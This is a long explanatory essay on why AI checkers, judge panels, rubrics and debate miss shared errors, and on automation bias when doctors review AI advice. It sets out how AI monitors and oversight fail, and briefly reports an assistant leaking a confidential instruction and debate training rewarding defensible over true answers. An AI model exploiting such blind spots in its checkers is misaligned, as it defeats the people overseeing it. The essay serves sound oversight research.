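Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. Out of 1,000 false claims, they accept 100 and 50.

| Correlation of errors | False claims both accept | Better checker's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 (0.5%) | 90% |
| 0.3 | about 25 (2.5%) | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 50 (5%) | 0% |

False agreement can't exceed 5%, because the better checker makes only 50 errors that the other could share. Even at a seemingly low correlation of 0.3, the other checker exposes only about half of those 50. The error rates are the same in all three rows, so you can tell little about how well two checkers work together from their accuracy alone.

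### Probes and model families

Gorbett and colleagues compared verdicts based on the probability a model gave to answering "Yes" when asked whether a claim was true with verdicts from a probe on the model's activations. When both methods were set to accept the same share of claims, pairs of models accepted 13.3% of false claims using the answer probabilities and 9.1% using the probes.

When these figures are split with the formula, nearly all of the improvement comes from the probes' greater accuracy. The part expected from independent errors fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' answers (0.28 compared with 0.25). The probes were also trained on labelled examples, which the models did not have when answering.

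Choosing a checker from a different model family is a common precaution. With one type of probe, the average correlation between errors was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But false agreement only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of probe it was slightly higher across families. Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement. The rest arises because two models that each accept many false claims will sometimes accept the same one by chance.

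Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%. A company choosing a checker would therefore learn more by testing pairs on its own task than by simply picking a model from a different developer.

Adding more judges also helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Under a standard formula, *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ are equivalent to *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 for a panel of nine, which makes the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

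In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones. Two judges built from the same Qwen model, differing only in their random training seed, had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Using different models helped, but a unanimous vote of ten was still much weaker evidence than ten independent votes would be.

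### Finding shared errors without the answers

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues detect some of it without that knowledge by pairing each claim with its opposite. For example, one pair is "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both share an error. The share of pairs where this happens is called the consistency floor, because the true rate of false agreement can't be lower.

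Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in ten of them. In six of those ten, both models also accept the true statement. The floor is then 6% and false agreement is 10%.

In the other four pairs, both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller". These verdicts are wrong but consistent, and they have exactly the same pattern as two correct verdicts on a pair where "larger" is true. Nobody can distinguish the two cases from the verdicts alone.

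The share of false agreement that the floor detects depends heavily on the method and the claims. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of the false agreement in their answers and 5% to 77% of the false agreement measured with probes. On three of the collections, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, and the floor alone could establish that 2% to 11% were false.

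The floor will probably do worse on confident errors than these figures suggest. A model that has learned a misconception as fact should accept the false statement and reject its opposite, and the floor can't detect errors that are consistent in this way. Gorbett and colleagues note that the floor approaches zero for models that answer opposites consistently, however many errors they share. The paired statements must also be real opposites, because a badly written pair in which both are true would count as an error when there is none.

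Their other approach ranks the claims that both models accept, so that a reviewer can read the most suspect first. One score measures how far each probe is from changing its verdict and takes the smaller of the two distances. It needs no marked answers beyond those used to train the probes. Of the 10% of claims with the lowest scores, 23% were false, compared with 10% of claims chosen at random. This is useful, but the score is another confidence signal, so claims that both probes accept firmly will be reviewed last.

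These tests may understate the problem because the models judged fixed claims from existing collections, and Gorbett and colleagues warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's answers. The tests may also overstate it, because the models gave their verdicts without reasoning first, and a checker that reasons at length might catch more errors.

### Are models' errors becoming more alike?

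*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked wrong options at random. More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different developers.

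This affects models used as judges. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong on the questions it had missed.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Without this adjustment, accurate models look alike even if their errors are unrelated. For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Among 130 models, the more capable ones still made more similar mistakes after the adjustment, and harder questions explained little of this.

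Their judges also favoured models similar to themselves. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Llama had been right 51% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 41%.

As models improve, their errors can become more correlated even while they share fewer of them, because each model makes fewer errors overall. Suppose two models each accept 10% of false claims, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors, and their successors each accept 5%, with a correlation of 0.5. The share of false claims that both models accept falls from 3.7% to 2.6%. But the share of one model's errors that the other catches also falls, from 63% to about 48%, so the second model contributes less even though the system as a whole has improved.

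Other studies found little overlap between models' errors. Tan and colleagues reported that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the errors that Qwen2.5-14B gave in every sample. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had three leading models check whether research reports and coding sessions met written requirements. The models' sets of errors overlapped by an average of 16.1% for the reports and 20.6% for the coding sessions, which Peng and colleagues call surprisingly low.

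These results conflict less than they seem to, because the percentages have different denominators. Suppose one model gets 100 questions wrong. A second model gets 84 of them right, repeats the first model's wrong answer on 10, and gives a different wrong answer on 6. Kim and colleagues count only the 16 questions both models got wrong, so they would report agreement of 10 out of 16, or 63%. Tan and colleagues count all 100 of the first model's errors, so they would report 10%. Both figures would be correct, but the 10% figure is the relevant one for someone hoping the second model will object.

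Two checkers' errors can also be meaningfully correlated even when their overlap is low. Suppose each checker gets 10% of items wrong, and their overlap (the errors they share divided by the errors that either makes) is 20%. Both are then wrong on 3.3% of items, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. The correlation is about 0.26, the same as Gorbett and colleagues found across model families. Each checker would still expose two thirds of the other's errors.

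The tasks also differ in how many wrong answers are possible. A trivia question has many, a four-option question has three, and a true-or-false claim has one, so two models that both misjudge the claim must give the same wrong answer. Tan and colleagues also used a second model that was much larger than the first.

### Rubrics as checklists

The closest AI equivalent of a diagnostic checklist is a rubric, a list of requirements that a judge model checks one by one. For a research report, one requirement might be a source for each figure.

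In Peng and colleagues' tests, leading models judged whether requirements were met about as accurately as trained annotators. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7% on research reports, compared with 94.5% for the annotators, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% on coding sessions, compared with 90.5%. Each score is the average of accuracy on requirements that were met and accuracy on requirements that weren't. The models' mistakes included accepting partial evidence as full compliance and adding conditions that the rubric didn't contain. Every tested model scored lower on coding sessions when it judged four or five requirements at once, often by more than ten points.

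Peng and colleagues also asked the same judge repeatedly and took a majority vote. Most of the improvement came within three to five votes. Further votes did little, because they can't correct an error that the judge makes every time.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether a different kind of judge would catch the confident errors of Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each of seven rating tasks, such as scoring essays or conversations, and looked at how three language models had judged the same 84 items.

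The language models gave Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. The figure would have been about 50% if they had given that answer only as often as they did on comparable items. They also repeated 86.5% of the most confident errors made by Perplexity's Decider, a second model of the same type, compared with an expected 48%. Repetition was also most common among the verdicts that Jev gave with the most confidence.

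This makes it harder to save money by combining judges. The language models cost 16 to 325 times as much as Jev, so one option is to keep Jev's confident verdicts and send the rest to a language model. This can be more accurate than the language model alone only when Jev keeps a right verdict that the language model would have got wrong, and such cases were rare. Even with the confidence cutoff chosen in hindsight, no such combination using the cheaper language models beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 percentage points, though it often cut costs by more than half.

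The 96% figure probably overstates how often models share plain factual errors. On the tasks with several human raters, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items where the raters disagreed. Jev and the language models also tended to give lower ratings than people did, perhaps because people followed conventions that the written rubrics left out. In some of these cases, the models' only error may have been rating more strictly than the average person. On health conversations with yes-or-no requirements, language models repeated 44% of the Decider's confident errors, compared with an expected 25%.

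A rubric's contents probably matter as much as those of a doctor's checklist. A criterion like "The answer is accurate" gives a judge no new information. A more specific one, like "The answer places the Battle of Waterloo in Belgium", supplies the missing fact, but whoever writes it has to know the fact and expect the mistake. Neither study tested judges without a rubric, so neither shows how much any kind of rubric helps.

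### Debate as a forced alternative

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides between them. Researchers proposed debate as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. They hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to refute. Debate also forces the judge to hear the case for an alternative answer.

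Debating doesn't seem to make the debaters less sure. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, staged 60 debates on policy questions between ten models and asked each model to estimate its chance of winning privately. The average estimate rose from 73% after the opening speeches to 83% after the closing ones. In 62% of debates, both sides ended at 75% or more, although only one could win. When models debated copies of themselves and were told that their chance was exactly 50%, their average estimate still rose to 57%.

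The models are now old, and a debater's confidence in winning isn't the same as confidence that its claim is true. Still, the increase resembles the one Kämmer and colleagues found among students who had a checklist.

Whether debate helps the judge matters more for oversight. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Judges chose between two statements before and after reading a debate. In some tests with AI judges, the researchers first gave the judge a false belief about the wider topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

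| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2, given a false belief | 17% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a false belief | 4% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given a false belief | 13% | 8% |

The improvement among people was statistically significant, while people who questioned a single AI expert arguing for one answer did not improve. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its rise may be luck. But another group, who read debates before discussing them, improved by a similar amount, from 52% to 63%, although that gain wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests.

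People who were less confident before the debate gained about four points more than those who were more confident. This difference could be due to chance. If it is real, debate helps least with the errors people are surest of.

Debate sometimes corrected Gemini's false beliefs, but GPT-5.2 and Claude moved further towards theirs. An instruction in the prompt gave the models these beliefs, so they may partly have been playing a role. A misconception learned in training could respond differently to debate.

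Discussion among AI judges created pressure to conform. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority with the right answer abandoned it 16.5% of the time, while those in the minority with the wrong answer corrected it only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, minority judges abandoned right answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time. Mixing models therefore seems to help more when they discuss a case than Gorbett and colleagues' results for separate verdicts suggest. For people, discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, and a simple vote worked about as well.

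In a simpler form of debate, one model proposes an answer and another criticises it, or agrees if it finds no fault. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, using five pairings of a stronger model and a weaker judge. In three pairings, the judge was 7 to 16 points better at telling right answers from wrong ones than when it heard only from the proposer. Most of the gain came from accepting fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, debate made no difference.

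Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the pairings where it failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without testing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could easily check both conditions before relying on a critic. The critic's opening statement provided nearly all the benefit, so the later rounds used computing time for almost no gain.

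All of these methods depend on somebody proposing the right answer. In Carro and colleagues' debates, one side always had to defend the true statement, much as Kämmer and colleagues' complete checklist always included the right diagnosis. A critic that is free to choose its side will agree with the proposer if it shares the proposer's misconception. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *FindTheFlaws* that training a model to win debates could reward it for choosing an answer it can defend more easily than the right one, which it may recognise from patterns it can't put into words.

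### Checks outside the models

When a critic claims that a program fails on a particular input, anyone can check the claim by running the program on that input. The result doesn't depend on whether the critic, the judge and the author share misconceptions. Running code, looking up a source and checking a formal proof all provide evidence other than a model's judgment, although each tests something narrower than whether the answer is right.

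Running a program shows what it does on particular inputs, but not what it would do on others or whether the tests check for the right behavior. Elasky and colleagues used a collection of programming problems with newly generated tests because the original tests had passed too many wrong programs. Tests also don't help when they contain their author's misunderstanding. If a model takes "median" to mean "average" and writes both the program and its tests, the program may pass every test.

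An AI assistant can also break the rules while producing a program that works. Peng and colleagues used rubrics covering each entire coding session, partly because tests of the finished code can miss unsafe behaviour along the way. In one of their examples, an assistant rightly refused to reveal a secret key but disclosed a confidential instruction in its explanation. A judge model approved the reply because it had not revealed the key.

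Looking up a source can settle what it says, and some of debate's early success may have come from such lookups. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate clearly helped judges when the debaters could quote a passage the judges couldn't see, and helped less when the judges could read it too.

But retrieval can fail if the source is wrong, or if the model finds the wrong page or misreads the right one. About a third of Mistral-7B's confident errors remained when Huang and colleagues supplied reference text. In Wind and colleagues' radiology tests, searching a reference site didn't lower the rate of confident high-risk errors. Retrieval, like a second model, therefore needs separate testing on confident errors.

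A formal proof gives the strongest guarantee of the three. The author writes a theorem and its proof in a precise language such as Lean, and a small program checks that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. If the program accepts the proof, the theorem as written is true, even if an unreliable model produced the proof. Ten models agreeing that an informal proof looks right would be much weaker evidence.

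The proof checker can't establish that the theorem as written is the intended one. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning. A theorem with contradictory assumptions is easy to prove but useless. A person still has to read the definitions and the statement, but these are often far shorter than the proof. Most claims about medicine, law or history can't be proved this way, because they depend on facts about the world and not only on axioms.

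People can use the formula for false agreement to design such checks. A test suite, a reference book and a formal statement all contain errors, but those errors are unlikely to match a model's misconceptions unless the model wrote the tests, chose the book or translated the statement. Giving that work to someone who hasn't seen the model's answer keeps the correlation between errors low, which is also why screening programmes blind the second reader.

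## People reviewing confident AI advice

A person often has to judge whether an AI system's answer is right because no program, source or formal proof can settle it. This person usually sees the AI's answer before forming an opinion, unlike a second reader of mammograms who isn't shown the first reader's conclusion.

### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) alongside the usual reference material. Half the doctors got the suggestions unaltered, while the other half got suggestions in which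 the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases.

Participants could choose whether to consult the suggestions, and according to NEJM Clinician, about 70% in both groups did. Three doctors who didn't know which group a participant was in then scored the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

| | Unaltered suggestions | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
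|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases with unaltered advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the planted errors lowered the reasoning score by about 28 points on the cases that contained them. If the 30% who didn't consult ChatGPT were unaffected, the errors lowered the scores of those who did by about 40 points.

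Both groups could use ChatGPT, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. The errors were also deliberate and affected half the cases, probably far more than ChatGPT would have got wrong by itself. Doctors may notice more easily that a tool is unreliable when it is wrong so often, so rarer errors could be harder to catch.

The usual name for this problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion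 was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of each gap must come from correct suggestions helping the radiologists.

*Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* gives a better measure of the harm because family doctors diagnosed skin lesions before and after seeing fictitious AI advice. When the advice was wrong, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points, while the doctors' average confidence rose by 5.7 points.

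### Whose opinion comes first?

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, tested whether doctors do better if they give their opinion before or after the AI does. The researchers gave GPT-4 custom instructions to analyse a case, compare its conclusions with the doctor's and criticise both. Seventy American doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering, while the other recorded their own answers first, then saw the AI's and could revise.

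| | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor without AI | 75% | – |
| Doctor first, then AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI first, then doctor | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

The first row comes from the answers the doctor-first group gave before seeing the AI's. Both workflows scored significantly higher than those answers, but did not differ significantly from each other. The 95% interval for the difference between them ran from 1.7 points in favour of the doctor going first to 7.6 points in favour of the AI going first. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored significantly higher, by 8.9 points.

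The AI outscored unaided doctors by 12 points, so any arrangement that moved doctors closer to its answers would probably raise their average score. Everett and colleagues planted no errors and didn't compare the two workflows on cases where the AI was wrong, so their results don't show that seeing the AI's answer first makes doctors better reviewers. In the doctor-first group, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12 (8%).

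When doctors went first, their answers also influenced the AI, because they pasted them into the chat along with the case. Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases to see whether the AI's own list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases in the doctor-first group and 3% in the AI-first group, even though the model was instructed to disregard the doctor's answers. A doctor who sees the AI agree may take this for a second opinion when the AI is partly repeating the doctor's own answers. Having the model analyse the case in a separate session should prevent this.

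### Supervising a model that knows more

Reviewing is harder when the model outperforms the reviewer on the subject. Researchers in scalable oversight study how people can supervise models more capable than themselves. In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. One explanation was that cross-examining the model had exposed its mistakes.

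Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suspect that many participants simply answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 two-option questions, and the model gets 75% right whether or not the person knows the answer. With this strategy, the person gets all 40 right, plus 45 of the other 60, for a total of 85. That beats both the model alone, which would get 75, and the person alone, who would get about 70 by guessing the rest. Yet the person has caught none of the model's 15 errors on the questions they couldn't answer. If a later model correctly answers every question the person can, the strategy will do no better than the model alone.

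Human review also fails when the reviewer shares the model's mistaken belief. The reviewer has no reason to question an answer they already think is right, and the model's agreement seems to confirm it.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts from the 2022 experiment. On factual questions, people who ended up with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. This fits the suspected strategy but doesn't prove it, because people probably also send more messages about harder questions. On questions about long stories that participants had no time to read in full, the number of messages made no significant difference.

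They also ran two new experiments. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the paper, describes the first in more detail. They gave 192 people four two-option questions each, on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. When asked directly, GPT-3.5 got exactly three of each person's four questions right. People scored 55% unaided and 69% after chatting with the model, significantly less than the model's 75%. A second group, who first read the model's arguments for both options, scored 73%.

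Reading both arguments forces people to consider an alternative, but it didn't significantly improve overall accuracy. It did help on the questions the model got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that analysis in advance. Across both groups, people correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong, or 38%. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people noticed contradictions in what it wrote, pieced the answer together from its replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work on a model whose false beliefs are consistent.

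In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each. For every question they recorded how likely they thought each option was, read GPT-4's answer and spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The researchers told them that the AI was right most of the time but not always (its accuracy was 75%). Half the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. They scored 73%, and those without the list scored 74%.

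Ten other people who used only web search also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answers may have moved most people's scores closer to the AI's own accuracy, raising the weakest and lowering the strongest, but ten people are too few to establish that.

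Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after their research, even when the answer was wrong, although confidence rose less in those cases. Many said they had found nothing to contradict the AI. This is weak evidence from someone who might not recognize a contradiction. Experts thought only 39% of GPT-4's research questions on its wrong answers were likely to help a non-expert. Most participants were not experts and the models are old, so specialists might do better.

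### When a wrong doctor and a wrong AI agree

In *AI and XAI Second Opinion*, Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024) call it false confirmation when an AI system endorses a doctor's wrong decision. In a later thesis, Rosenbacke (2025) distinguishes this from two errors that occur after the AI and the doctor disagree.

| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Doctor is right at first** | Agreement on the right answer | False conflict error, if the doctor switches to the AI's answer |
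| **Doctor is wrong at first** | True conflict error, if the doctor overrides the AI | False confirmation error |

Rosenbacke and colleagues estimate from simulations that false confirmation could lower diagnostic accuracy to between 5% and 30%. That range follows from the simulations' assumptions and is not a measured rate. The doctors who used AI in Everett and colleagues' trial scored above 80%.

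As with two models, the rate depends on how much the doctor's errors overlap with the AI's. Suppose the doctor is wrong in 20% of cases and the AI in 10%, with a correlation of 0.3 between their errors. Both are then wrong in 5.6% of cases. Even if they always give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, about 93% of the answers they agree on are right. Keeping a diagnosis that the AI confirms is therefore usually sensible, which makes the exceptions hard to catch.

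Observed data come from a few small or specialised studies. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment by Rosenbacke in which doctors assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none of them revised a wrong decision that the AI had confirmed, and these false confirmations made up two thirds of all errors in the study. That figure doesn't measure how often false confirmation happens, because if doctors resolved every disagreement with the AI correctly, false confirmation would account for all the remaining errors, however few there were.

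Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate. The experts followed the AI more closely when its estimate was close to their earlier, mistaken one, and they became more confident. Part of this could be experts repeating themselves, since an expert who makes the same estimate twice will be near any AI estimate that was close to the first. Time pressure made the experts rely more on the AI overall, but how much they relied on it depended less on how close its estimate was to their earlier one.

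The largest set of observations, 4,905 decisions by dermatologists, is in Victor Rosenbacke's bachelor's thesis, *Why Better Information Does Not Ensure Better Decisions* (2026). The dermatologists often changed their diagnosis when the AI disagreed, which helped when the AI was right and did a lot of harm when it was wrong. When the AI agreed, they rarely changed their diagnosis, whether or not it was right. Even the most accurate quarter of the dermatologists didn't reliably notice when the AI had agreed with a wrong diagnosis.

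### Asking doctors whether to trust the AI

Doctors could ignore an AI's wrong advice if they could tell when it was wrong. *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) tested a simple prompt to make doctors consider whether the AI was right. Twenty doctors in Japan read 20 patient histories, each with an AI system's list of ten possible diagnoses, and had three minutes per case to name up to three diagnoses of their own. The AI's list contained the right diagnosis in half the cases. Ten of the doctors also had to decide, for each case, whether the list contained the right diagnosis.

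Those doctors included the right diagnosis in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for the others. The difference was not significant, and the study was only large enough to detect an improvement of about 15 points or more. Their judgments of the AI's lists show why the prompt may not have helped.

| | List contained the diagnosis | List didn't contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor trusted the list | 87 | 64 |
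| Doctor didn't trust it | 13 | 36 |

The doctors could tell good lists from bad ones to some extent, but they trusted nearly two thirds of the bad ones. When they judged a list correctly, they got the diagnosis right 54.5% of the time, compared with 20.8% when they misjudged it. The same knowledge probably explains both the correct judgments and the correct diagnoses, because a doctor who recognises the disease can easily see whether it is on the list. The difference therefore doesn't show that judging the AI better would lead to better diagnoses.

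### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend that doctors make their own decision before consulting an AI system. This preserves an opinion that the AI hasn't influenced. It also creates a record of every disagreement, so a hospital can send those cases to a third person or later check how often doctors gave up a right answer.

The added time seems modest. Doctors who went first in Everett and colleagues' trial took 57 seconds longer per case, or about 9%, a difference that could be due to chance. After excluding six participants who hadn't followed the instructions, the difference was 92 seconds, or 15%, and statistically significant. A hospital would also have to pay someone to settle the disagreements.

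Evidence is mixed on whether holding back the AI's recommendation, or making people commit to an answer before they see it, reduces automation bias. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises research in which interfaces that do this reduced automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than having the AI explain its reasoning. But three interventions of this general kind failed in a study of 373 people making decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

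Having reviewers record their own answer before they see the AI's may do little good if they can then freely change it. The family doctors who diagnosed skin lesions gave their own diagnosis before they saw the wrong advice, and Recchia and colleagues' participants recorded their own probabilities before they read GPT-4's answer. Both groups still moved towards the AI's errors. The first answer is more useful if any difference from the AI's answer automatically triggers another check.

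Even that works only if the reviewer has a reasonable chance of answering correctly unaided. Suppose an AI answers 100 two-option questions and gets 25 wrong, and a reviewer answers them separately. If the reviewer is equally accurate whether the AI is right or wrong, the two would disagree as follows.

| Reviewer's accuracy alone | AI errors flagged, out of 25 | Right answers flagged, out of 75 |
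|---|---|---|
| 55% | 14 | 34 |
| 75% | 19 | 19 |
| 90% | 23 | 8 |

Unaided participants in Recchia and colleagues' first experiment were right 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. Someone who knew the subject better than such a reviewer would have to recheck 48 answers to find 14 errors.

Reviewers flag fewer errors when they share the AI's misconceptions. If the 90% reviewer shares the AI's false belief on ten of its 25 errors, they can flag at most 15. Having the doctor answer first can't prevent false confirmation, because the doctor has already made the error when the AI repeats it.

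### Is a clinician in the loop a safeguard?

The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI output before anyone acts on it. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., The BMJ, 2026) argues that this shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, and that patients can't rely on clinicians' review as a failsafe. Clinicians already work at the limits of their time and attention, and they often can't see how the AI reached its conclusion.

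Toro-Tobon and colleagues give the example of a specialist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the AI's view may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and risking liability if the AI turns out to be right. A doctor can therefore have good reason to accept the AI's view without believing it. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) make a similar case in *Who's really in the loop?*, published in The Lancet, and call such oversight more symbolic than substantive.

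The best reply is that human review can work under the right conditions. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises an article in which van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen list four conditions. Clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. Meeting these conditions would address much of Toro-Tobon and colleagues' complaint, since a hospital can give doctors more time and protect those who override the AI for good reasons.

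Clinicians in practice can also gather evidence for themselves, which is another argument for human review. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that on complex reasoning tasks, AI alone can beat doctors who use it, but notes that such tasks don't reflect the breadth of clinical practice. In a written case, the doctor and the AI have the same information, but a doctor who examines the patient may find something the AI never had. That could expose an error that rereading the case would not.

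Making doctors more sceptical of AI in general is unlikely to be enough. Medical Economics cites a review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. It also reports that people, especially highly trained experts, often override algorithms even when told the algorithm is more accurate. A doctor who rejects more advice overall will catch more of the AI's errors but also discard more of its right answers.

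The Pakistani trial suggests that the four conditions may not be enough either. The doctors had 20 hours of training on language models and an average of 12.5 minutes per case, and they were free to ignore ChatGPT, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. Knowing how a system works doesn't give a doctor the medical knowledge to recognise a particular wrong diagnosis.
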